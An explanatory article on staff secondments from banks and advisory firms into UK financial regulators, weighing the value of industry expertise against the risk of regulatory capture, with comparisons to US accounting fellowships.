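# Industry secondments into financial regulators and the risk of regulatory capture

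## What a secondment into a financial regulator is

A secondment is a temporary loan of an employee. The employee works under the direction of the borrowing organisation, stays employed by the one that lent them, and expects to return to it. Financial regulators, the public bodies that oversee banks, insurers and similar firms, borrow staff from the firms they oversee and from the accountancy and consulting firms that advise those firms. They also lend out their own staff.

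Regulators usually take secondees from industry for their practical knowledge. Someone who has spent ten years building a bank's credit models knows things about them that a regulator's staff would struggle to learn from documents. The usual worry is that the secondee, who goes back to the bank afterwards, might knowingly or unknowingly tilt regulation towards the industry, which is called regulatory capture. In 2025 a House of Lords committee urged the UK's two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to explore a formal system of secondments to and from regulated firms. Sam Woods (2026), then chief executive of the PRA, replied that the PRA already ran secondments in both directions and preferred to keep them selective.

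### The regulators and their supervisors

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated most of British finance until 2013, when Parliament split its work between the PRA and the FCA. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms are financially sound, meaning that they have enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to pay what they owe. The PRA's *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2026/27* (2026) also names the protection of insurance policyholders as a primary objective. The FCA regulates how a far larger number of financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, including the high-street banks that the PRA also supervises.

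Supervisors are the staff who follow particular firms. In an ordinary week a PRA supervisor might read a bank's latest figures on capital and funding, question its finance director about a new line of lending, and help assess the bank's application to change the model it uses to calculate capital. Much of this work informs the firm's Periodic Summary Meeting, an internal review at which staff consider the risks the firm could pose and set the supervisory strategy for the coming period. Woods explained that the PRA is moving these reviews to a two-year cycle. The FCA spreads its staff more thinly, giving a dedicated team only to the firms with the greatest potential effect on consumers and markets and supervising most of the rest in portfolios of firms with a common business model.

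Regulated firms fund both the PRA and the FCA. The PRA needs £345.3 million for 2026/27, according to the Bank of England's 2026/27 statement of fees and levies. Annual fees supply £329.2 million of that, including £206.4 million from banks and other deposit takers. The FCA put its requirement for the same year at £788.9 million. Penalties retained from the previous year reduce the amount firms must pay to £716.5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final regulated fees and levies for 2026/27* (2026).

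Industry money pays both a regulator's permanent staff and its secondees. The levy that funds permanent staff is compulsory and pooled, so no single bank can use it to raise or cut a supervisor's salary, whereas a secondee's salary depends on one particular firm.

### Employment, direction, pay and length

LexisNexis' *Seconded employee meaning* notes that UK legislation has no general definition of a secondment. Its meaning comes from the agreements between organisations, which are similar across public bodies. The Welsh Government (2026) calls the permanent employer the "home" organisation and the temporary workplace the "host". The Civil Service uses "inward secondment" for bringing an outsider into a department and "outward secondment" for sending a civil servant elsewhere. The PRA and the FCA are not Civil Service departments, so these terms illustrate common practice but do not bind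 them.

The secondee's employment contract with the home organisation stays in force throughout. The Local Government Association's *A Guide to the Law on Secondments* (2020), written for councils, explains that a secondment varies only some of the contract's terms, and that the employee must agree to this beforehand. A host that no longer wants a secondee can only end the secondment. The home organisation then decides whether to discipline or dismiss the person for their conduct.

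The host directs the daily work. In the association's sample agreement, the host names a line manager and the secondee agrees to follow the host's reasonable instructions. LexisNexis, by contrast, describes a seconded employee as usually under the direction and control of the home employer. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since an employer can keep control of the contract while letting the host choose the tasks. A regulator needs to choose the tasks itself, because a bank employee who worked in the PRA's offices but took instructions from the bank would be the bank's representative.

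Pay arrangements vary more. Under the standard Civil Service terms, the secondee stays on the home employer's payroll and the host reimburses the cost, including national insurance and pension contributions. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024), which invites technology employers to lend staff to government, adds that the host must pay VAT because it is in effect buying a service. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) also used a swap arrangement, in which it kept paying the official it lent and the Civil Service received someone from the private sector in return.

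Civil Service guidance allows secondments of several months to two years, or longer with a specific business reason. The digital programme offers six to twelve months. Some secondments last much longer. The FCO listed one inward secondment that ran from May 2011 to July 2015, which is longer than the four years the FCA normally lets a lead supervisor stay with one firm.

A very long secondment can stop being one in law, whatever the parties call it. The Local Government Association describes *Celtec Ltd v Astley*, in which the government had seconded civil servants to a training body for three years, after which they resigned to join it. In 2006 the House of Lords held that their employment had passed to the training body on the day it took over the business, even though everyone had agreed to a secondment. The ruling applies when the work itself moves to the host along with the people, so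 it would not apply to a bank that lends an analyst to the PRA.

### Why the return matters

When a bank lends a risk analyst to the PRA for a year, a PRA manager sets the analyst's work and judges it from week to week, but the analyst's next pay rise and promotion depend on the bank. Secondees typically receive their pay awards from the home organisation, according to the Civil Service. Personnel Today, writing about staff on loan to companies overseas, advises that the home employer also keeps responsibility for salary reviews and the power to dismiss, and that the employee still owes it a duty of loyalty. A raise from the host may be temporary. Under the Local Government Association's sample agreement, the salary returns to the contractual figure when the loan ends.

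Some ordinary good practice for secondments looks odd when the host is a regulator. Government Digital and Data recommends regular contact with the home organisation and career conversations before the secondee returns. That is sensible for a software developer on loan to a ministry, but for the risk analyst it could mean discussing a next job with the bank while still helping to supervise banks. The association's sample agreement also obliges the host to give the home organisation whatever information it reasonably requires about the secondee's performance, and lets any party end the loan with a month's notice. A regulator that signed these terms unchanged would have to report to a bank on its employee's performance as a supervisor, and the bank could recall the employee.

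These terms establish who controls the analyst's rewards, but not how the analyst will behave, and they do not necessarily encourage leniency. A bank may value someone who comes back knowing what supervisors look for, and a secondee who hopes for a permanent job at the PRA has good reason to impress it.

### Other ways of bringing in outside expertise

Regulators can get the same knowledge in several other ways. Woods listed targeted secondments separately from recruiting people with industry experience and using senior advisers. The three differ mainly in who employs the person and what that person expects to do next.

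| Arrangement | Employer during the work | Who sets the tasks | What usually comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward secondment | Home organisation | Regulator | Return to the home organisation |
| Permanent hire from industry | Regulator | Regulator | Nothing fixed |
| Contractor | Self-employed, or an agency | Regulator, within the contract | Another client |
| Senior adviser | Regulator engages them directly | Regulator | Nothing fixed |
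| Practitioner panel member | Their own firm | The panel's remit | They never leave their job |
| Skilled person | An outside firm | The outside firm, within a scope the regulator sets | Other clients, often banks |

A permanent hire may well go back to banking, and a contractor's next client may be a bank, but neither has a particular employer waiting for them. Senior advisers are usually people with long careers in finance, whom the regulator engages for their judgement. Practitioner panels are standing committees on which people from regulated firms comment on a regulator's policies. Their members openly speak for the industry and do none of the regulator's work.

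Skilled person reviews are reports on a firm by an outside expert, which either regulator can obtain under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The large accountancy firms that carry out these reviews also lend staff to regulators. The regulator can either appoint the expert itself or order the firm to provide the report, in which case the regulator must nominate or approve the expert. The firm must give the expert reasonable assistance, and a court can enforce that duty. Under the original Act, the FSA could only require the firm to provide the report; the power to appoint the expert directly came with the 2013 reorganisation.

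The regulated firm usually signs the contract and in practice bears the cost. Of the 31 reviews that the FCA commissioned in 2025/26, the regulated firm appointed the expert in 26 and the FCA in five. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £2.5 million each on average. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* page shows eight more commissioned from April to June 2026, and the regulated firm appointed the expert in all eight.

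Reviewers can have divided loyalties too. After banks mis-sold interest rate hedging products to small businesses, the FCA relied on skilled persons to check the compensation the banks offered. Martin Wheatley, then the FCA's chief executive, accepted in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that these were mostly the four large accountancy firms, and that they did other work for the banks. He was still comfortable that they had stayed independent in the scheme, and said it was very difficult to find anyone with no commercial tie to the banks. A secondee from one of those firms would bring a similar tie. But a skilled person examines one firm from outside and gives the regulator a report it can question or reject, whereas a secondee works inside the regulator under one of its managers and may help decide what it does next.

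### Two hard cases

In a secondment into a financial regulator, a firm temporarily lends the regulator one of its employees. The firm remains the employer, the regulator sets the tasks, and the employee returns to the firm at the end. For example, a consulting firm might lend the FCA a specialist for nine months, free of charge, while continuing to advise banks. Payment varies too much between agreements to be part of the definition, and government has accepted secondees at no charge before. A list that the business department, BIS (2013), released under the Freedom of Information Act marks several secondees from the big accountancy firms as "part funded" and records one PwC senior manager, on loan for six months in 2012, as costing the department nothing.

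The consulting firm charges no fee for nine months of a specialist's time that it could have billed to clients, so it presumably expects some benefit, even if only a specialist who can tell banks how the FCA thinks. This creates a conflict of interest because the firm's clients include banks that the FCA regulates. The FCA may not regulate the consulting firm itself, so checking only whether the secondee's employer is a regulated firm would miss the conflict. The case would fall outside the definition of a secondment only if the specialist took instructions from someone outside the FCA. A specialist who answered to a partner at the consulting firm, for example, would be providing free consultancy.

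A banker who resigns to join the PRA for two years, with a letter from the bank promising a job afterwards, is harder to classify. By the definition this is a hire, because the bank's contract has ended and only the PRA can set the banker's pay or dismiss them. Yet the banker expects to return to the bank, just as a secondee does, and that expectation is what makes a secondee's position delicate.

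Two related arrangements preserve a formal link with the old employer, which a banker who resigns gives up. The University of Oxford allows, in exceptional circumstances, a form of secondment in which the employee takes unpaid leave and the host employs them directly, while their service with the university continues unbroken. *Talent Mobility Guidance for Knowledge Asset Opportunities* (2024), from the Government Office for Technology Transfer, describes a career break as a pause in employment, along with all salary and benefits.

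The promise probably matters more the firmer it is. A written guarantee of a named post at a stated salary leaves the banker in nearly the same position as a secondee, whereas many people leaving a job are told informally that they would be welcome back. In either case, a list of secondment agreements would omit the banker, and a study that tracked job changes would count the banker as having left the bank for good, so a regulator that wants to know about such promises has to ask its recruits.

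## Secondment programmes at the Bank of England, the FCA and other supervisors

UK financial regulators seem to have few secondees at any one time. The FCA had an average of 15 in 2025/26, alongside more than 5,000 employees. The PRA also takes secondees from regulated firms, but it gave no numbers when it recently described this to Parliament. The most detailed information about which firms lend staff to regulators comes from Freedom of Information requests by journalists and is more than ten years old.

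### The FSA and the 2008 crisis

In September 2007 the mortgage bank Northern Rock needed emergency funding from the Bank of England. The FSA, which supervised Northern Rock, publicly admitted in March 2008 that its supervision had been weak. It responded mainly by hiring, and its 2009/10 business plan describes a programme of closer supervision for large firms, for which it would recruit about 280 additional staff. It also engaged senior advisers. One of them, Graeme Hardie, who joined part time in September 2008, had spent 27 years at the RBS banking group before becoming an executive director of Abbey National, according to Mondo Visione's *FSA Announces The Appointment Of Two Senior Advisors* (2008).

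The FSA took far fewer secondees than the number of people it planned to hire. In the financial year 2009/10 it took 32 secondees from six firms and paid nearly £500,000 for them, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA pay half a million pounds for firms' secondees* (2010), which drew on a request by the Financial Times. Three were accountancy firms (KPMG, Ernst & Young and PwC), two were law firms (Herbert Smith and Clifford Chance), and only one, Standard Chartered, was a bank. An FSA spokesman said it was common practice to take secondees from industry and to send staff the other way, for specialist insight and experience.

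The accountants received £163,000 of the total, so about two thirds of the money went to the law firms and Standard Chartered. The average payment was less than £16,000 per secondee. That would not cover a year's salary for a qualified lawyer or accountant at any of these firms, so either most of the secondees stayed for only a few months or their employers paid part of the cost. Without comparable figures from before the crisis, it is impossible to tell whether the crisis led the FSA to borrow more people.

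### Counting the FCA's secondees

The FCA took over the practice along with much of the FSA's work. In 2014 it received 25 people from the four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and EY, and sent five of its own staff to them. It released these figures in response to another information request, as Accountancy Age reported in *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants*. The FCA added that it exchanged staff with "various professional and financial services firms" for "a managed period of time", but did not say how long that period usually was. The figures also exclude secondees from banks, insurers and law firms.

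Eleven years later the balance looked very different. In a 2025 reply to the Lords committee that wanted a formal secondment scheme, the FCA said it was hosting 14 secondees and had 28 of its own staff out on loan. The 28 had gone to international regulators, other regulators, central government departments and the legal sector. The FCA listed no regulated financial firms among the destinations, although it said it had exchanged staff with industry in the past and would consider doing more of it. The "legal sector" may include law firms that advise banks, so some of the 28 may have been working for businesses with regulated clients. The FCA did not say where the 14 incoming secondees came from.

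| Body and period | Secondees in | Staff out | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSA, 2009/10 | 32 | Not given | People over a year, from six named firms |
| FCA, 2014 | 25 | 5 | People over a year, four accountancy firms only |
| FCA, 2025 reply | 14 | 28 | People on loan at one moment, all organisations |
| FCA group, 2025/26 | 16 | Not given separately | Average over the year, all organisations |

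The 2014 and 2025 figures do not show whether the FCA has switched from borrowing staff to lending them. In 2014 the FCA may also have had staff on loan to the Treasury or to foreign regulators, but the count would not have included them. The figures for incoming staff are no easier to compare. If the 25 accountants of 2014 each stayed for six months, spread evenly over the year, only 12 or 13 would have been at the FCA on a typical day. If each stayed for the whole year, there would have been 25. The FCA may therefore have had about as many secondees in 2014 as it has now, or many more, depending on how long the accountants stayed and how many people came from other kinds of firm.

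The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) records an average of 16 secondees across its group in both 2024/25 and 2025/26. The group includes the Payment Systems Regulator, which the FCA is absorbing. The FCA itself had 15, which is consistent with the 14 it reported to the Lords. The number of secondees held steady over the two years while the average number of contractors, who are also short-term staff, fell from 121 to 85.

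The accounts are less informative about staff seconded out, because they count them in a single line with employees on parental leave and long-term sick leave. That line averaged 175 people across the group in 2025/26, down from 225. If 28 of the 175 were on secondment, most of them were on leave, and the fall of 50 may be unrelated to secondments.

### Who pays for the FCA's secondees

The 16 secondees cost the FCA group about £0.5 million in 2025/26, or roughly £30,000 each for a full year. Its employees cost about £95,000 each on average, including national insurance and pension contributions. The FCA therefore spends about a third as much on a secondee as on a typical employee, even though specialists from professional firms are unlikely to be cheap.

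The most likely explanation for the gap is that the home organisations of at least some secondees still pay a good part of their salaries. Part-time secondments could also explain some of it, and another public body might lend someone for nothing. If regulated firms or their advisers are among those paying, they are subsidising the regulator's staff by choice, whereas the levy is compulsory. The FCA does not publish a breakdown by lender, which would show whether this is happening and take up only a few lines in the accounts.

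The FCA made 393 external appointments in 2025/26, according to the same accounts. In its reply to the Lords, it said that half of its 50 most senior leaders had worked in private-sector financial or professional services. Someone at the FCA who has worked in a bank is therefore much more likely to have changed jobs than to be on secondment. Secondees could still have disproportionate influence if they work on important decisions, but the FCA's published figures do not show which teams they join.

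The FCA has described the purpose of secondments only in general terms. In 2014 it spoke of critical skills and the exchange of good practice. In 2025 it listed secondments, recruitment and training as ways to get the technical knowledge it needs for a reformed model of supervision. Neither statement links secondees to payments, cyber security or AI, but the FCA's work in those areas is growing, so it seems reasonable to guess that the knowledge it needs includes them.

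### The PRA and the rest of the Bank of England

The selective approach that Woods described to the Lords in June 2026 covers secondments with other regulators and central banks as well as with regulated firms, and it could mean four secondees or forty. Forty would be noticeable at the PRA, which is much smaller than the FCA. Woods said it was cutting about 140 full-time posts, just under a tenth of its workforce, which implies a little over 1,400 staff before the cut.

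The number of secondments may be rising. The PRA's *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) lists "increased secondments" among the ways the PRA developed its staff's skills in a year when it cut its budgeted headcount by 4%. The phrase appears between mentions of a refreshed learning framework and continued training, so it probably refers mainly to PRA staff who went elsewhere to gain experience, not to bankers joining the PRA. The report does not give the size of the increase or the starting number.

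Woods described the work behind one set of outward secondments. The Office for Investment: Financial Services, which opened in October 2025, helps foreign financial firms set up or expand in the UK. The PRA supported its launch, alongside the Treasury, the FCA and the City of London Corporation, partly by lending staff. The service gives firms early guidance on the PRA's requirements and on how to apply for authorisation. The staff on loan therefore help firms that hope to enter the UK market, though this is very different from placing a supervisor inside a bank. Woods gave no comparable example for inward secondments, so it is unclear whether the bankers who come to the PRA work on model approvals, policy or something else.

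When an MP asked how many staff the financial regulators had lent to their counterparts elsewhere in the EU, a Treasury minister gave no figure. The minister said that the regulators ran secondment programmes with financial firms and other regulatory bodies, and that the numbers were a matter for the regulators. The exchange is on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

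The Bank of England has lent people to the Treasury for decades. On 1 January 1972 the Treasury had four secondees from "industry or commerce", two of them from the Bank, which continued to pay their full salaries. The other two cost the Treasury an estimated £16,635 a year, including travel, according to Hansard (1972). The Bank had been in public ownership since 1946, so half of the secondees classed as coming from industry or commerce came from a public central bank. Modern totals could mislead in the same way if they do not name the lenders.

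### The Treasury's secondees from finance

The Treasury is a useful comparison because it has published a separate count for finance. It is a ministry and does not supervise firms, but it writes much of the legislation under which the PRA and the FCA work. Between October 2025 and September 2026 it took in 20 people from the financial sector and two from industrial companies, and sent out six of its own staff, all to the financial sector. Lord Pitt-Watson gave these figures in a written answer of 4 December, published as UK Parliament's *Treasury* (2026).

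The Treasury was asked only about finance, industry, food companies and charities, so its full total may well be higher. Even so, 20 people from finance in a year is a lot for a department much smaller than the FCA, which has about 15 secondees at a time from organisations of every kind. Some of the difference may again come from counting people over a year instead of on one day. The rest could be because a Treasury secondee may help to shape policy for a whole industry but does not supervise their employer's competitors, so those firms have less reason to object.

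Six months earlier, in answer to a question, the Treasury's Economic Secretary, Rachel Blake, had also named the organisations that had exchanged staff with the department since July 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026), those that lent it staff include the insurer Aviva, Lloyds, the consultancy Oliver Wyman, PwC and TheCityUK, which promotes the UK's financial industry. The Bank of England and the FCA are also on the list. Blake did not say how many people each had lent, or for what work.

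Judging by her list of destinations, most of the six staff who went out to "the financial sector" may have gone to public or semi-public institutions. The list has no high-street banks, but includes the government-owned British Business Bank and National Wealth Fund, two international development banks, and Flood Re, a reinsurance scheme for homes at risk of flooding. The two answers cover different periods, though, and a secondment to a commercial bank in the summer of 2026 would have started too late to appear on Blake's list.

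### Accounting fellows in the United States

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought in practising accountants since 1972. Its professional accounting fellows spend two years in the Office of the Chief Accountant, which advises the commission on accounting and auditing. Their work is better documented than that of any secondee at the FCA or the PRA. According to the SEC's job notice, fellows may join teams that develop new rules, help oversee the bodies that set accounting and auditing standards, and take part in consultations in which companies and their auditors ask the SEC how to account for something.

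The SEC's intakes of fellows are also small. Mondo Visione reported that the SEC selected two in 2005, one of them a senior manager at Ernst & Young in Cleveland. Accounting Today's *SEC Chief Accountant Adds Three Accounting Fellows* describes another intake, of senior managers from BDO Seidman, Grant Thornton and PwC.

These fellows are often discussed alongside secondees, but by the usual definition they are fixed-term hires rather than staff on loan. The SEC's *Professional Accounting Fellowship Program* (2022) states that fellows must end all employment with their old firm before the fellowship begins, and the SEC employs them from then on. They have the same responsibilities as permanent staff in their group, except that they must stay out of all matters related to their former employer.

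The SEC also controls who becomes a fellow. A secondment needs the home organisation's agreement, so a bank can offer only the people it would like a regulator to have. Would-be fellows apply as individuals, so an accounting firm can encourage a favoured manager to apply but cannot send one. Applicants write an essay of eight to ten pages on a current problem in accounting, auditing or corporate reporting and recommend solutions. Finalists spend a day with the office's staff, who interview them one by one, question them about their essays in front of other applicants, and then question the group on SEC policy for about an hour.

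This arrangement avoids several of the problems of a secondment, because the old firm no longer pays the fellow and has no right to call them back. But the post is limited to two years, so a fellow knows from the first day that they will need another job fairly soon, and a large accountancy firm is an obvious place to look. The old firm could also still promise the fellow a job afterwards, like the promise made to the banker who resigns to join the PRA.

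A second American regulator has adopted a similar design. In March 2026 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, launched a fellowship for experienced auditors. It wanted people with recent practical experience to work on new and existing standards and advise on emerging issues (PCAOB, 2026). Fellows join as full-time employees for two years, and the PCAOB's *Audit Practitioner Fellowship* lists research projects and staff guidance among their other tasks. The board also inspects audit firms, but it did not advertise inspection as one of the fellows' duties. This keeps fellows away from judgements about individual firms, though the standards they help to write will apply to the firms they came from.

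If the FCA replaced its 15 secondees with two-year fellows on the SEC's terms, its accounts would show no secondees, but just as many people with recent industry experience would be doing the same work.

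## The expertise gap and the argument for borrowing industry staff

The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee recommended a formal secondment system in its June 2025 report, *Growing pains*. It had spent more than a year studying a duty Parliament gave the PRA and the FCA in 2023 to support the growth and international competitiveness of the economy, particularly financial services, as far as their main objectives allow. During the inquiry it heard that supervisory teams mostly had little or no experience of the businesses they supervised.

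In response, the committee recommended that both regulators explore sending supervisors to work at regulated firms and bringing in firms' employees. It also asked them to review pay to attract people who had worked in the industry, and to look into reports that supervisors changed posts too often. It accepted that secondments could lead to capture or expose firms' commercial secrets, but thought that regulators could put suitable protections in place.

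The argument for borrowing staff has five steps:

1. Supervisors lack practical knowledge of the firms they oversee.
2. Training and requests for data cannot give it to them.
3. Public pay cannot attract and keep enough people who already have it.
4. A secondee passes it on to the staff who remain.
5. The regulator can contain the risks.

A regulator that doubts any of these claims has a reason to consider alternatives to secondments. For instance, if better pay would attract the same people permanently, it could hire them instead.

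### Do supervisors lack practical knowledge?

The Lords debated *Growing pains* for nearly three hours on 11 March 2026. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2026), no speaker mentioned secondments, but two complained about regulators' inexperience. Lord Kestenbaum, a former member of the committee who has spent much of his career in regulated businesses, had often found senior regulators constructive but thought the middle and junior ranks too often failed to understand financial businesses. Lord Johnson of Lainston, who ran an asset management firm for 15 years, said the people in charge had no real experience of running financial firms.

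The FCA's figures are a partial answer to Johnson. Half of its top 50 leaders have a background in finance or professional services. The FCA also told the committee that it had appointed 21 outsiders to its top 150 or so posts between April 2023 and June 2025. Nine came from the private sector, and another four from public bodies but had previously worked in financial or professional services. Professional services include law and accountancy, so some of these people may have advised banks without running any part of one.

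The figures have no bearing on Kestenbaum's complaint, which was about staff below the top 150. The FCA said its front-line roles draw on experience from finance, government, technology and law enforcement, and that it has a group of technical specialists with deep industry expertise. It did not say what share of its supervisors had worked in a regulated firm.

The PRA has also offered evidence from a survey of the firms it regulates. Woods reported that 95% of respondents in 2025 agreed they had an effective relationship with the PRA. More than 90% agreed that they could reach the right people and that supervisors communicated clearly and promptly. Both results were a few points lower than in 2024, partly because the PRA included every credit union for the first time.

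Woods acknowledged that some people would be sceptical of a survey in which a regulator asks firms about itself. Their scepticism is reasonable, because firms need the PRA's approval for new senior managers and capital models, which gives them a motive to be polite. Miles Celic, the chief executive of TheCityUK, told the committee that one person in the industry feared an enforcement "punishment beating" for criticising a regulator in public, and the committee found its witnesses much franker in private. Even an honest answer would be hard to interpret, since a bank might get on well with a supervisor who never noticed its weaknesses. The results Woods gave are about access and communication, so a firm could agree with every statement and still think its supervisor knew little about banking.

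The private complaints are probably biased the other way. A bank that disliked a supervisor's decision might sincerely blame the supervisor's ignorance. A more informative test would be to have experienced practitioners, with no stake in the firms, read a sample of old supervisory files and count how often the supervisor missed something someone from the industry would have caught.

Some of the complaints may not be about knowledge. Johnson blamed MiFID, a set of European rules that changed how investors pay for brokers' research on companies, on people who did not know how brokers produce research or who pays for it. He said that small companies had lost coverage as a result. But an official could understand the research market and still think that investors were paying too much. Lord Lilley and Lord Vaux, who both sat on the committee, said regulators were cautious largely because they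 would be blamed if a firm failed, and borrowing a banker for a year would not change that for the PRA.

The complaint also does not distinguish knowledge of the trade, such as how banks build credit models or how insurers price annuities, from knowledge of a particular firm. Secondees bring plenty of trade knowledge, but knowledge of a firm comes mainly from supervising it. When the FCA replied to the committee, only 66 firms had a named contact there, although it planned to add more. A firm without one may reach someone who knows the trade well but knows nothing about the firm. The committee's concern that supervisors change posts too often is also about knowledge of particular firms, and secondees who leave after a year would make that problem slightly worse.

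Some supervisors probably do lack practical knowledge, since Kestenbaum's complaint is specific and came alongside praise for their seniors. It is much less clear how many do, or in which teams.

Practical knowledge can also mislead. Lord Eatwell said in the debate that credit derivatives, contracts that pass on the risk of a borrower defaulting, were once welcomed as an efficient way to manage risk across the financial system but turned out to be the engine of its collapse. A secondee from a bank's credit derivatives desk in 2006 could have taught supervisors exactly how the contracts worked, and might well have passed on the market's confidence in them too.

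### What data and training can supply

Regulators already collect a lot of information. Baroness Noakes, who chairs the committee, said firms had described being inundated with requests, and Vaux added that the purpose was often unclear. Regulators also have far more staff than they used to. Lord Pitt-Watson recalled a calculation, which he believed was by the economist Andy Haldane, that there was one regulator for every 11,000 people in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011. If firms still find supervisors inexperienced, more data and staff may not solve the problem.

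Suppose a bank's quarterly figures show that its mortgage model now predicts smaller losses than it did a year ago. A supervisor can see the change and ask for an explanation, but someone who has built such models might ask straight away whether the bank had dropped the worst years of the last recession from its data. Questions like that matter more when supervisors receive less data, and the PRA is reducing what firms must report. Its first round of cuts to banks' reporting took effect at the end of 2025 and should save banks about £26 million a year, and it has reduced insurers' reporting by about a third.

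None of this shows that training would fail. A supervisor can learn to ask about missing recession years. One who has reviewed the mortgage models of six banks will also have seen choices that an employee of one bank never sees. The PRA counts training among its main ways of building expertise, and neither regulator has argued that training cannot provide the expertise needed. The committee's recommendation calls for more practical understanding but does not compare secondments with a serious training programme.

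Some of what firms want does not depend on expertise. Noakes complained that banks wait years for permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and that few mid-sized banks have obtained it. The PRA now aims to decide first-time applications within eighteen months and promises to review complete applications for model changes within six months. It has also cut the average time to approve a senior manager from 62 days to 28 in about a year. Faster decisions are not necessarily good ones, but the PRA became faster without a large secondment scheme.

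The FCA has experimented with large language models that analyse text in applications and supervisory work, and the PRA is exploring them for extracting data and answering questions in plain language. These tools could close much of the expertise gap if the missing knowledge is in the documents firms submit. They would help less with knowledge that nobody at a bank writes down, such as which risk limits its traders treat as negotiable.

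### What public pay can buy

City AM's *Fewer than half of FCA staff happy with pay* reports that a Lords committee warned of a "massive pay gap" between regulators and City firms, and suggested that the government might have to let regulators pay outside their scales to keep staff. FCA staff are not badly paid by public-sector standards, and the FCA describes its employment package as one of the best among UK public authorities. Its average salary was £73,588 in 2025, up from £71,290 the year before, and 43 staff received more than £200,000, according to Financial Planning Today's *43 FCA staff were paid more than £200,000 last year*.

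Averages like these are a poor guide to the pay gap for any particular job. The FCA may pay its lawyers or economists close to what they could earn elsewhere, but derivatives specialists far less. It compares its salaries with outside offers every year, and publishing the comparison by type of job would show where it can compete.

The FCA told the committee that 6.3% of its staff were leaving voluntarily each year, the lowest rate since it opened. Unite the FCA, a union campaign, reports that 66% of staff name pay and reward as a top reason they would consider leaving within a year. The union is bargaining for more pay, so it has an interest in this result. Both figures can be true, because people who would consider leaving often stay. The FCA may keep most of its staff but fail to attract the specialists it lacks, and turnover figures would not show this because they exclude people who never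 applied.

The nine senior appointments from the private sector show that the FCA can hire experienced people at the top, where the jobs carry its highest salaries and presumably considerable prestige. The FCA may find it harder to recruit a banker in their thirties with a large mortgage, who is perhaps the person Kestenbaum would most like to deal with at the regulator.

The claim that public pay cannot attract such people is also too strong. If the FCA paid 100 specialists £50,000 a year more than it does now, its salary bill would rise by £5 million, before pensions and national insurance. That is about 0.6% of the funding it needs for 2026/27. The FCA limits pay because it must keep the levy on firms reasonable, while the PRA reviews its pay every year but does not try to match the private sector. These pay policies are choices, and regulators could reasonably ask the firms that complain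 about inexperienced supervisors to pay for better ones.

Even if a regulator could afford large premiums for a few specialists, paying them would annoy their colleagues. FCA staff already complain of divisive grading and opaque performance awards, according to the union. Using a secondee on a bank's salary avoids the argument about pay scales, but colleagues who do the same work for less may still resent it.

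The best reason to borrow industry staff, even if a regulator could afford to hire them, is that their knowledge goes out of date. Much of what a banker knows on joining the PRA in 2026 may be stale by 2031, especially in payments or trading. A regulator that depended on permanent hires would have to keep replacing people who were otherwise doing well.

### What stays when the secondee leaves

In Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants*, the government makes a similar case for secondments, describing them as a way to bring outside skills into the Civil Service and share them "for a set period of time". The time limit is a problem because a regulator keeps very little beyond the finished work if the secondee does it alone.

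Suppose a bank lends an analyst to the PRA for a year to review mortgage models. The analyst spends a few weeks learning the PRA's rules, reviews six models and returns to the bank. The PRA's remaining staff would find the seventh model no easier to review than they would have found the first. If two of them had worked alongside the analyst and led the last three reviews, they could probably review the seventh themselves, and they could teach someone else.

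That second version takes more staff time, because two permanent staff have to give up other work for it while the PRA is shrinking. Those colleagues may also leave. The PRA moves its managerial supervisors on after at most five years, and it says it is watching staff movements at lower grades closely after a recent voluntary resignation scheme at the Bank. A colleague who moves to another PRA team still knows about mortgage models. This is one reason to place the analyst with model specialists, who will see many banks' models, instead of with one bank's supervisors.

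The FCA has about 15 secondees. If each worked closely with five colleagues, they would reach 75 people, or about 1.5% of its staff, and all 75 would learn about working in a regulated firm only if every secondee came from one. A few secondees can fill particular gaps, but a regulator would need many more to change what supervisors in general know, and the PRA thinks such a large scheme is too risky.

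Sending supervisors out on secondment may be the better way to retain knowledge, since they return with what they have learned. But the staff the FCA had out on loan when it replied to the committee were with other public bodies and the legal sector, so few could have been learning how a bank works from the inside.

Neither regulator gave the committee any evidence on whether colleagues learn from secondees. Such evidence would not be hard to collect. Six months after a secondment ends, a regulator could ask the secondee's team which tasks they now do that they could not do before.

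### Can the regulator contain the risks?

The two regulators gave different answers to the committee. The FCA said in 2025 that it saw value in secondments and would consider opportunities to exchange more staff with industry, subject to conflict-of-interest risks and data confidentiality. Woods said in June 2026 that the PRA had not adopted a formal, large-scale scheme because such a scheme could create material risks of conflicts, capture and breaches of confidentiality. He preferred to keep secondments selective and build up the PRA's own staff.

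The two regulators differ less in practice than in tone. Both already exchange staff with industry, so both must think the risks manageable in at least some cases, and neither has promised the formal system that the committee wanted. The PRA seems mainly concerned about scale. Woods presented this concern as a judgement and mentioned no incident in which a secondee had leaked information or favoured their employer. The lack of a known incident proves little, because a secondee who gently talked a team out of a tough question would leave no trace.

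Woods rejected formality and size together, but a formal scheme can be small. It could offer ten places a year, publish rules on who may apply and what work they may do, and name the firms that lend staff. That might well be safer than an informal practice of the same size. Informal arrangements also tend to favour firms with contacts and staff to spare. A large bank can easily lend an analyst for a year, whereas a small building society might have only one analyst.

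Two critics in the March debate raised a problem that rules about individual secondees would not solve. One of them, Baroness Kramer, who had served on the parliamentary commission on banking standards after the 2008 crash, said the evidence to the committee showed the industry using the growth duty to pursue deregulation. She said the changes so far included easier capital requirements for banks and the end of the cap on bankers' bonuses. If she is right, regulators are already under pressure to see things the banks' way, and even a scrupulous secondee from a bank would add to it.

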